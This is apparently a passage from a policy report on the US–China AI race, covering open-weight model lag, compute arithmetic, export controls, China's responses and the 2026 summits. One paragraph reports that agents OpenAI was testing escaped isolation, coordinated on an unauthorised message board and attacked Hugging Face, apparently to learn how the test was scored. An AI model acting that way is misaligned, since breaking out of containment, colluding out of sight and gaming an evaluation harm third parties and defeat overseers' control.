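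*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far each open-weight model trails by finding when a closed model first reached the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 337, a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

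The measured lag depends on the date. It was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by one day each day until a stronger open-weight model appears. An average is steadier, and Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Its earlier estimate was three months, so the gap does not seem to be closing. Jamie Dborin had forecast in *Prediction* that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, the same day Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

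The choice of test makes a bigger difference. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train on questions like the public ones, deliberately or not. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, likewise thinks closed models are "more robust and generally useful" than open ones with similar scores, according to 4o4-ai's summary of his views.

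Unreleased models also make the American lead harder to measure. On 4 December Anthropic published charts that include three internal models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026; in Chinese, roughly "Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves and reveals three powerful internal models"). Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so the true gap is wider than the public one only if American companies hold theirs back for longer, which outsiders cannot check.

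### The falling price of a given level

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that AI algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. A developer who wants to reach today's level a year from now would therefore need only a sixth of the compute. If the improvement is steady, the compute needed after *t* months, as a share of what the leader used, is

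share = 6^(−*t*/12)

| Months after the leader | Share of the leader's compute |
|---|---|
| 3 | 64% |
| 6 | 41% |
| 12 | 17% |
| 24 | 3% |

A rival willing to wait a year can match an American advance for 17 percent of what it originally cost. This share works like the cost-exchange ratio from the SDI debate, but the comparison makes the follower's position look better than it is. A decoy would have defeated an interceptor on the day of the attack, while a follower who matches last year's model still has to compete with this year's.

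The same formula gives the lag of a follower with a fixed disadvantage. If the leader has *r* times as much compute, the follower catches up with a given level after

lag in months = 12 × log *r* ÷ log 6

With a tenth of the compute, *r* is 10 and the lag is about 15 months. The differences between the United States and China measured above give these results:

| What the ratio compares | American advantage | Predicted lag |
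|---|---|---|
| Total data-centre power | 2.3 | 6 months |
| Yearly investment | 8 | 14 months |
| Largest American site and Horinger | 14 | 18 months |
| Output of Nvidia and Huawei | 25 | 22 months |

The formula assumes that the follower's compute stays constant. Spending by the big American companies has grown about 1.7-fold a year. If a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute increased it at that rate, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability would fall about tenfold a year relative to the follower's own, rather than sixfold, and the lag would shrink from 15 months to 12.

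That is still three or four times the lag that Raschka and Epoch AI observe. A lag of three or four months would fit a follower with 55 to 64% of the leader's compute, a larger share than any of these measures gives China. The discrepancy is smaller for the private tests, because their lag of eight to ten months fits a share of 22 to 30%.

### Why the followers are closer than the arithmetic predicts

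Faster progress in algorithms cannot by itself make up for the difference in compute. For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute to lag by only four months, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability would have to fall a thousandfold every year.

A better explanation is that leading companies use only a small part of their compute to train any one model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates had typically been too high. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used in training, and a real training run might achieve a third of that. At that rate, Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents could do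 10^26 operations in about six weeks, and Colossus 2 could do them in three days.

A follower can wait six weeks. The larger American stock of chips therefore matters less for a single training run than for how many experiments a company can try and how many customers it can serve. The six-week figure is a calculation on paper, and memory limits and poor software would slow a Chinese run. Kaplan's statement also covers most Claude models, not all of them. In a LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the strongest ones may have used more.

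Followers also spend less on finding out what works. Kaplan's data show how much a company can gain without a better starting model. Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and its prediction error is called the pretraining loss. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for good answers to problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the note, reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 also had about the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o1 but scored only 137.

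OpenAI's o1 results in 2024 showed other developers that reinforcement learning could produce a large improvement, so they knew where to spend. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. Raschka puts it 130 days behind the first American model to reach its level. DeepSeek then published its method, so other followers did not have to work it out themselves.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this knowledge could help a follower. Suppose the leader uses five units of compute to reach a new level, one for the final training run and four for experiments that mostly fail. A follower that knows roughly what worked might need one unit for the run and one for experiments. If it has a tenth of the leader's compute, it has to wait for the compute required to fall by a factor of four, which takes about nine months. Without the knowledge, it would have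 to wait for a tenfold fall, which takes about fifteen months.

Nine months is close to the lag on the private tests. Practice on public benchmarks and copying of American models' answers probably explain part of the difference between that and three or four months, but nobody has published figures separating the two effects. Kaplan believes that algorithmic progress has contributed more than compute to recent growth in capabilities. If that is right, American companies get much of their lead from ideas, which are harder to keep from a rival than chips.

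### The case that compute still decides who leads

The American lead is short but has lasted. Open models have come close to the leaders on some tests but have not passed them. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on one Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, and cost half as much (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A few weeks later Anthropic released Fable 5.2. A company with more chips can try more ideas, and Kaplan, who emphasizes algorithms, still ranks compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. On this view, the follower saves money because the leader has already spent it, and a follower with nothing left to copy would have to pay for its own failed experiments.

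Moonshot's own progress supports this. Kimi K3.1 Pro differs from its predecessor, K3, mainly in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier 2026), Moonshot used substantially more compute for that stage than it had for K3. If reinforcement learning continues to need more compute, a run like the six-week one at Horinger could take six months.

Lambert expected the closed companies' compute advantage to give them a growing lead, especially since the second half of 2025, and is surprised that it has not. That counts against the strongest version of the case for compute. But he also thinks the long-run gap depends more on money than on technical ability. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, he expects closed companies to dominate at least one area where they could train models directly on feedback from their users. Such training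 requires many users and the chips to serve them.

Followers are at a much greater disadvantage in serving users than in training models. A company trains a model once but has to run it again for every request, and its rivals' published methods do not provide the chips for that. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei put off selling its AI chips worldwide in September because it could not meet demand in China.

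The Council on Foreign Relations, which favors keeping export controls, argues that the shortage will get worse as models improve and demand rises. It says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. This implies that Huawei makes less than one two-hundredth as much as Nvidia, a far smaller share than Somala and Bye's one twenty-fifth, though the two estimates may start from different years. The Council also calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. If so, American sales policy could change China's supply of computing power faster than Chinese factories can.

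Releasing a model's weights partly gets around the chip shortage, because anyone with spare chips can then run the model. Kimi can run in American and European data centres that Moonshot could never have afforded to build. But a company that runs Kimi on its own machines need not buy access from Moonshot, and Lambert expects only real revenue to bring in more investment. Releasing the weights may therefore leave a Chinese company with less money to train its next model.

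## How has China responded to American AI spending and chip controls?

American AI spending raises the cost of keeping up for China's government and companies, and export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy. Responses to the controls are easier to trace because the controls took effect on specific dates, unlike the spending boom.

### Four years of tightening and loosening

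Washington began with individual companies. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign firms that American companies may supply only with a licence. In October 2022 it restricted exports of a whole class of chips to all of China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces later developments up to September 2025. The law firm Pillsbury describes the loosening of early 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) covers the latest rule.

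| Date | What Washington did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted advanced AI chips and the machines that make them | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Extended the limits to weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for China | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory and blacklisted 140 more Chinese entities | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips | Tighter |
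| April 2025 | Blocked the H20, Nvidia's main remaining chip for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Dropped the Diffusion Rule but restricted chip-design software | Both |
| July and August 2025 | Lifted the software limits and allowed the H20, for 15% of the proceeds | Looser |
| January 2026 | Allowed sales of the stronger H200, case by case, for a 25% fee | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad, and chip sales to five more countries | Tighter |

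Each time the United States tightened its early controls, Nvidia released a chip that fell just under the new limit. After October 2022 it sold China the A800, which exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second, down from 600 for the chip it replaced, and the H800, a version of the H100 with similarly slowed links. When the Commerce Department restricted those too, Nvidia introduced the H20. Chinese companies therefore kept buying American chips legally. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected that China would have 2.7 million of these modified Nvidia chips and 1.9 million Huawei chips by the end of 2025. The Nvidia figure is probably too high, because the projection assumed H20 deliveries that the April block interrupted.

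The rule of November 2026 closes the largest remaining gap in the controls, which let Chinese companies rent the best chips in data centres in Malaysia or Singapore even though they could not import them. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s, less than a hundredth of Huawei's Horinger site. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above that level have until February 2027 to get a licence or face restrictions.

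The rule may not be final. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). About a week later, White House adviser Kevin Hassett said that Washington would tighten them if it confirmed that the most advanced chips had reached China.

### Old projects and new labels

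Soviet ministries filed years of old work under an anti-SDI heading because it brought them money. Chinese ministries and companies have the same incentive to relabel old work as a response to American policy. Americans on both sides of the debate over chip controls have reason to support such claims, because critics want to blame the controls for every Chinese advance and supporters want to credit them with every Chinese difficulty.

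The chip controls cannot have started a Chinese effort that began before October 2022, or at least one that began before the United States blacklisted Huawei in 2019. If China would have had a good reason to make the effort anyway, the controls may only have sped it up.

| Response | Type | Earlier sign | Part played by American pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| State money for chip-making | Symmetric | National fund, 2014 | Sped it up |
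| Huawei's AI chips | Symmetric | First Ascend chips, 2018 | Sped them up |
| Large data centres | Symmetric | National computing network, February 2022 | Coincided at first, then sped them up |
| Efficient training | Asymmetric | Normal practice everywhere | Sped it up |
| Open-weight models | Asymmetric | Tsinghua University's GLM-130B, August 2022 | Mostly coincided |
| Training on American models' answers | Asymmetric | Little | Mostly coincided |
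| Smuggled and rented chips | Asymmetric | No need for them | Caused them |
| Wide use of good-enough AI | Asymmetric | National AI plan, 2017 | Mostly coincided |
| Cheap military drones | Asymmetric | Swarm test, 2017 | Coincided |
| Limits on mineral exports | Asymmetric | Cut-off of supplies to Japan, 2010 | Caused the recent ones |

### Building the same things

China's government announced in 2014 that it wanted a world-leading chip industry by 2030. Its main instrument, the national chip fund, raised 139 billion yuan that year, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in 2024. The first round was not a response to American chip controls. The third was two-thirds larger than the second and came nineteen months after the October 2022 controls, so American pressure plausibly made it bigger. Five American companies will invest as much as the third round raised in about three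 weeks of 2026, though the fund pays for chip factories and their suppliers rather than data centres.

Huawei has more obvious reasons to resent Washington, which blacklisted it in 2019. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026) (roughly, "DeepSeek goes to the core and delivers the lifeline domestic chips most need") traces the industry's change of attitude to the blacklisting, when many companies realised they could lose access to a chip or an operating system overnight. It argues that the best time to develop domestic chips was seven years ago and the next best is now. Huawei had announced its first Ascend AI chips in 2018, so it had a product to fall back on.

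Huawei's Ascend chips lacked good software and a leading AI company willing to use them. In December 2026 DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the system already handles substantial live traffic. In a two-hour sample, requests averaged 98,000 tokens (word fragments), and the median wait for the first word of a reply was 277 milliseconds. Most of the input came from a cache, which made the job easier. The same code also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so DeepSeek has not committed to Huawei.

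Chinese chips run finished models well but struggle with the harder task of training them, according to Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, nevertheless expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2027 or 2028. They describe the relationship as an exchange, since DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs" and Huawei has no leading laboratory to prove its chips. The controls did a lot to bring the two together, because DeepSeek would have had much less reason to rewrite its software for a weaker chip if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted.

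The data centres are less clearly a response to the United States. In 2022, months before the October controls, China launched its National Unified Computing Power Network, which pools computing across the country much as a grid pools electricity. Its target for 2025 was 300 exaflops (an exaflop is 10^18 operations a second). CSIS estimated that five American laboratories already had about thirty times as much at the end of 2024. Later Chinese plans, including the roughly $106 billion a year mentioned earlier, probably owe more to American spending, because ChatGPT's success gave companies everywhere a reason to build.

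As part of this effort, Beijing has limited imports of American chips, even those Washington has approved for sale. Washington cleared H200 sales in January 2026, but Nvidia had sold none by late February, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping without explaining why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, adds that Beijing had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

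An H200 computes at the same speed as an H100 and has better memory. The chips in Hong Kong therefore represent about two-thirds as much computing power as all the Ascend 910B and 910C chips Huawei had sold by March. Beijing is making Chinese companies wait for chips they want and Washington had agreed to sell. It has some reason to distrust the supply, since Chinese buyers lost access to the H20 in April 2025 and regained it in August. But China's plan for self-reliance is older than that interruption, and the government might have restricted imports even if American policy had been steady.

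### Getting round the shortage

Chip controls shaped how DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024. The company used H800s, the Nvidia chips with the slower links, and its engineers wrote low-level code to manage the traffic between them. A buyer of unrestricted chips would have had less need for such code. DeepSeek put the cost of chip time for the final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments.

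But DeepSeek's efficiency has other sources too. The company grew out of a quantitative trading firm, where engineers worked to make hardware run faster. According to 凤凰网, Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of another Chinese AI company, has said that Nvidia's Jensen Huang once visited DeepSeek to ask its young engineers about a data-transfer bottleneck in Nvidia's own chips. American companies also want cheaper training, and algorithms improve about sixfold a year across the industry. The controls strengthened a motive that Chinese engineers already shared with everyone else in the field.

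Chinese companies release free models mainly for commercial reasons. Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years in the technology business in China, says in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, written for the Asia Society, that Alibaba released its Qwen models to attract cloud customers, DeepSeek to recruit researchers and MiniMax to win over developers. People had downloaded Qwen models more than 700 million times. He attributes the releases to competition among companies struggling to survive, not to a state plan, and points out that ByteDance keeps its popular Doubao model closed. Meta had also given away its Llama models in 2023. The chip shortage gives Chinese companies another reason to release models for free, since the models can then run on other people's chips, but it would be a mistake to read the practice as a response to Washington.

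Graylin adds that the government can still direct these companies when it cares enough, and that it has recently pushed laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. A commercial habit can therefore later become national strategy, roughly as Soviet design bureaus found patrons for Skif.

Americans and Chinese dispute how much Chinese laboratories gain from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee that Chinese laboratories use it "to compensate for their deficit in compute". Chhabra is head of national security at Anthropic, which sells the models in question. Graylin replies that all laboratories distil, that China produces more than 40% of the world's AI papers, and that the American company Cursor built a coding model on the Chinese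 Kimi K2.5. The point about papers is weak, because good researchers can copy too. His best point is that a cheap shortcut appeals to any company that is behind. Chinese companies would have used distillation without the controls, though copied answers are worth more to a company short of chips.

Smuggling is the one response the controls clearly created. The firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China despite the restrictions, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts with its share of cooling and networking, that is equivalent to about a million H100s, though the chips are probably of several generations. Huawei's total sales of the 910B and 910C by March were slightly lower.

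Officials suspect the Singapore company Megaspeed of diverting some of the chips, according to *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026). The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian entities on 23 November, after the press reported that the department had paused its investigation.

Renting has a similar cause, since Chinese companies would have less reason to send their work to Malaysia if they could install the chips at home. Customers have delayed or cancelled $12.6 billion of cloud business since the November rule, according to SemiAnalysis, which expects Chinese laboratories to adapt again by training at home and running their models abroad.

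*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and rental, together with an end to H200 licences, would widen the American advantage in compute in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. If American capacity stays about the same, this implies that Chinese compute would fall by half, so these three channels would otherwise supply about half of the compute available to Chinese companies in 2027. That is far more than any improvement in efficiency could quickly replace.

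### Good-enough AI and cheap drones

A country with fewer chips can also compete on how widely it uses AI. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) ranks China ahead of the richest democracies in raw materials, energy and connected devices, behind them in chips and cloud computing, and level with them in AI models. Given those strengths and weaknesses, it makes sense for China to rely on cheap models inside Chinese-made devices whatever Washington does.

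More than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to an official estimate in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), a Global Times article. Graylin says 54% of the world's new industrial robots are in China. He also cites reports that American forces planned recent operations against Iran with a model about 20 months old, because certifying a newer one takes more than a year. If that is right, a rival whose best models are three months behind America's could still have a more advanced model in military use.

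In 2017, when China could buy any American chip it could afford, it set out a plan to spread AI through its economy. American pressure explains at most the timing of some later steps. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* gives equal weight to industry constraints and Beijing's own policy, which seems about right.

China's cheap military drones probably did not begin as a response to American chip controls, although a small drone can recognise targets with a modest model on an ordinary processor that no export rule covers. A state-owned Chinese electronics group flew a swarm of 119 fixed-wing drones in 2017, five years before the controls of October 2022. The clearest case of one side responding to the other is American. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous weapons, and gave China's advantage in numbers as the reason.

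### Rare earths

China's strongest response came largely outside AI, through controls on exports of rare earths. These are 17 metals whose uses include magnets for cars, wind turbines and missiles, and China refines more than 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, Beijing began to require case-by-case licences for exports of seven of them. In October it added five more and claimed authority over foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that this claim over foreign products copied a method Washington had long used for chips.

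China imposed the April limits mainly in response to tariffs, but they soon affected American chip controls too. In July 2025 Commerce lifted its new limits on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licences for rare-earth magnets. China's October limits followed an American rule that extended the blacklist to firms at least half owned by blacklisted companies. After Trump and Xi Jinping met that autumn, each side suspended its measure for a year.

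Another set of Chinese export limits is easier to link to the chip controls. On 3 December 2024, the day after the Commerce Department restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and munitions. It suspended the ban as part of the truce.

Both suspensions now run only until January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that, the day before the rare earth suspension was due to expire, Beijing extended it by two months to 10 January 2027. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) gives 27 January as the end date for the suspension of restrictions on critical mineral exports to the US. China never suspended the export licensing it introduced in April 2025, which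 still covers dysprosium and terbium, two elements needed for high-performance magnets.

The rare-earth limits lose China some sales and create a risk that customers will pay for mines and refineries elsewhere, which takes years. But they got Washington to withdraw a control. They also meet the conditions that separated successful arms build-ups from failures better than the chip controls do. They hurt at once, the United States could not quickly offset them, and Beijing showed that it would lift them in exchange for concessions.

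### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Official Chinese documents are mixed evidence on whether China wants to reach superintelligence first, as American writers often assume. The State Council's AI plan of July 2017 set the ambitious goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but it contains no mention of superintelligence. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks. The term can also mean general-purpose AI such as a chatbot.

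Both sides can cite the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI. Chhabra takes Xi's instruction to "face up to the gap" and his admission that China was short of basic theory and key technologies as proof that China is trying to overtake the United States. But the official headline on the session emphasized self-reliance and applications. Four months later, the State Council's "AI Plus" plan called for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but set no comparable target for the power of the best model.

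Graylin concludes that the two countries are playing different games, which he explains using the stag hunt, or trust dilemma, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch hares alone. In his account, the United States is chasing the stag by itself while China collects hares. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, likewise contrasts an American sprint with a Chinese marathon. If they are right, the argument for a commanding lead is much weaker, because a government that does not expect a decisive prize will not spend much to avoid losing it.

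Chinese companies state more ambitious goals than their government does. DeepSeek's founder has said that his goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate goal. Beijing could also be hiding its intentions. CSIS suggests that it might conceal large computing clusters inside aluminium smelters or other power-hungry sites, so that Americans would learn of a breakthrough only a year or two later. That is possible, but the theory is hard to refute because a successfully hidden programme would leave no evidence.

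The chips in Hong Kong are better evidence of Beijing's views than any of the speeches. A government that believed superintelligence was two years away, and that the winner would take everything, would hardly leave 600,000 H200s in a warehouse to encourage domestic suppliers. Beijing seems to expect a longer contest, in which owning the factories matters more than having the best model in 2027. It may be wrong, and it could change its mind quickly if an American model alarmed it.

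### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the controls say critics are judging them by the wrong test, since they were designed to slow China down rather than to extract promises. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) quotes Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, calling the controls an asset that would "impose costs on adversaries" and in time weaken them on the battlefield. Chhabra wants to keep China behind "for as long as possible". CSIS expects the controls to raise the price of entry until patchwork solutions fail, since one frontier model may need millions of chips by 2030.

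There is good evidence that the chip controls slowed China. DeepSeek cannot buy enough compute, and Chinese chips are still poor at training. David Feith, a former Trump administration official, calculates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Xiang Ligang, who has no wish to make America look good, told the Global Times that the gap between the best models "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters cost so much.

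Graylin objects that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from more than a year to two or three months while Washington was tightening chip controls. That does not show that the controls failed, because the gap might have closed completely without them. Chhabra asks where the two countries would be had there been no controls, but nobody can observe that.

A better objection is that the controls push China to build a chip industry that American rules cannot reach. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* makes this case while conceding that the policy bought time. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* calls restriction "a delaying action at best". American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* answers that China "already has the motive" to build its own chips. China set up its chip fund in 2014,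 before the controls, which supports that answer. But Huawei's partnership with DeepSeek suggests that the motive has grown since.

Rhodium's scenarios allow a rough test. They estimate how many times more compute the United States will have than Chinese companies in 2030:

| American policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Looser, with regulated rental | 5 times | 3 times |
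| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Even if the critics are right that strict enforcement guarantees fast growth in Chinese production, on these numbers the American advantage in 2030 would be fivefold, which matches the best result under the looser policy. The critics therefore have to argue from what happens after 2030, when a China with its own chip industry would be beyond the reach of American controls, or from the sales that American firms lose. Rhodium expects a muddle between the two policies.

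The defenders' claim that the controls have nothing to do with bargaining is weaker, because it was true only until 2025, when the Trump administration began to trade the controls. According to the Congressional Research Service, some former officials have objected that exchanging security decisions for trade concessions or revenue goes against past American practice. The administration took 15% of the proceeds from H20 sales and a 25% fee on H200 sales. BIS, the Commerce Department's export office, justified the H200 sales by saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Washington did not ask China for limits on AI in any of these deals.

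The controls have also spread beyond the few military technologies they were meant to protect to much of the chip and computing industry, as Paul Triolo describes in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*. The wider the controls get, the harder it is for Chinese officials to see what change in conduct would get them eased.

Chhabra calls China's dependence on foreign chip-making machines "a decisive point of strategic leverage—if we choose to maintain it". As with Amodei's plan, if Washington must always maintain this leverage, it cannot trade it for an agreement. Washington openly traded away only one control, on chip-design software, and in return American companies regained a supply of magnets they had received until that April.

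## Has the American lead brought China to the table?

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC in May 2026 that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails for AI because the United States was ahead, and that he did not think there would be talks if China were leading (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). China did come to talks, at three summits that year. But nothing the two governments have announced would stop a laboratory in either country from building a stronger model, which is the kind of limit a commanding lead is supposed to produce.

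### Beijing, Washington, Shenzhen

AI played a small part in President Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May, the first by an American president in nine years. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* lists AI among the subjects the leaders discussed "lightly". Treasury Secretary Bessent described a planned protocol of best practices to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models. Officials were worried about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had led banks to rush to repair their software. Bessent expected to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the protocol and then "roll those out to the world".

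The two governments described the visit differently. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, writes that Washington advertised deals while Beijing advertised a doctrine, "strategic stability". Four months later they had signed nothing on AI, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, though they had agreed to hold a new round of talks on AI safety. American and Chinese officials had already met about AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put that pledge in writing.

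In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

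The first AI dialogue of Trump's second term took place in September, during trade talks between Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. In public, Trump sounded much less interested. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and on the morning of his summit with Xi he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", which he said was China's position too. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and called for AI that stays "always under human control".

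Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September produced the only detailed text. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh of eight items. The two sides set up an AI Dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but replaces "AI" with "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI. The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the new name, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The Chinese list doesn't include this agreement and uses "AI" throughout.

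That disagreement is a reason for caution about the third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, because the evidence for an agreement there comes mostly from the American side. Trump said the leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The day after the meeting, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. On the day of the meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the two leaders as far apart.

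| Summit | AI in the American account | AI in the Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A protocol to keep powerful models from criminals and terrorists | Little, with the stress on "strategic stability" |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence" Dialogue, an incident channel and a new shared name for AI | An AI Dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails", and humans involved in military decisions | AI "always under human control" |

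### What each side gave

On AI itself, China agreed to ongoing talks and accepted an incident channel that Washington had proposed. If Bessent's account of Shenzhen is accurate, China also accepted a principle about military decisions. In May Bessent was planning American rules for the world, but by September the United States had settled for exchanging views with China. Beijing also gained a standing forum where it takes part as the other AI power, a status Xi claimed in his talks with Trump.

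Both sides gave more on trade. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that by May the United States had eased its controls on Nvidia's H200 and on mid-range chips and equipment, while China had suspended its newer controls on rare earths. Washington had also cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200. In September the two sides arranged a reciprocal tariff cut covering $30 billion. BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, puts the reductions discussed in Shenzhen at roughly $60 billion in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

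Xi did not get looser chip controls, which Roytburg reports were among his top requests in September. Washington instead restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the two leaders held hands and hugged briefly but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. So Washington did not trade chips, its strongest advantage, for limits on AI, and China did not offer such limits to get them.

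### Why did the talks happen?

The timing gives Bessent some support. Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 what Mythos could do, and within six weeks Chinese officials were discussing guardrails. But they had also gone to talks in Geneva in 2024, before Mythos existed and when the American lead was longer. If an American lead brings China to talks, a shrinking one should have made Beijing less interested.

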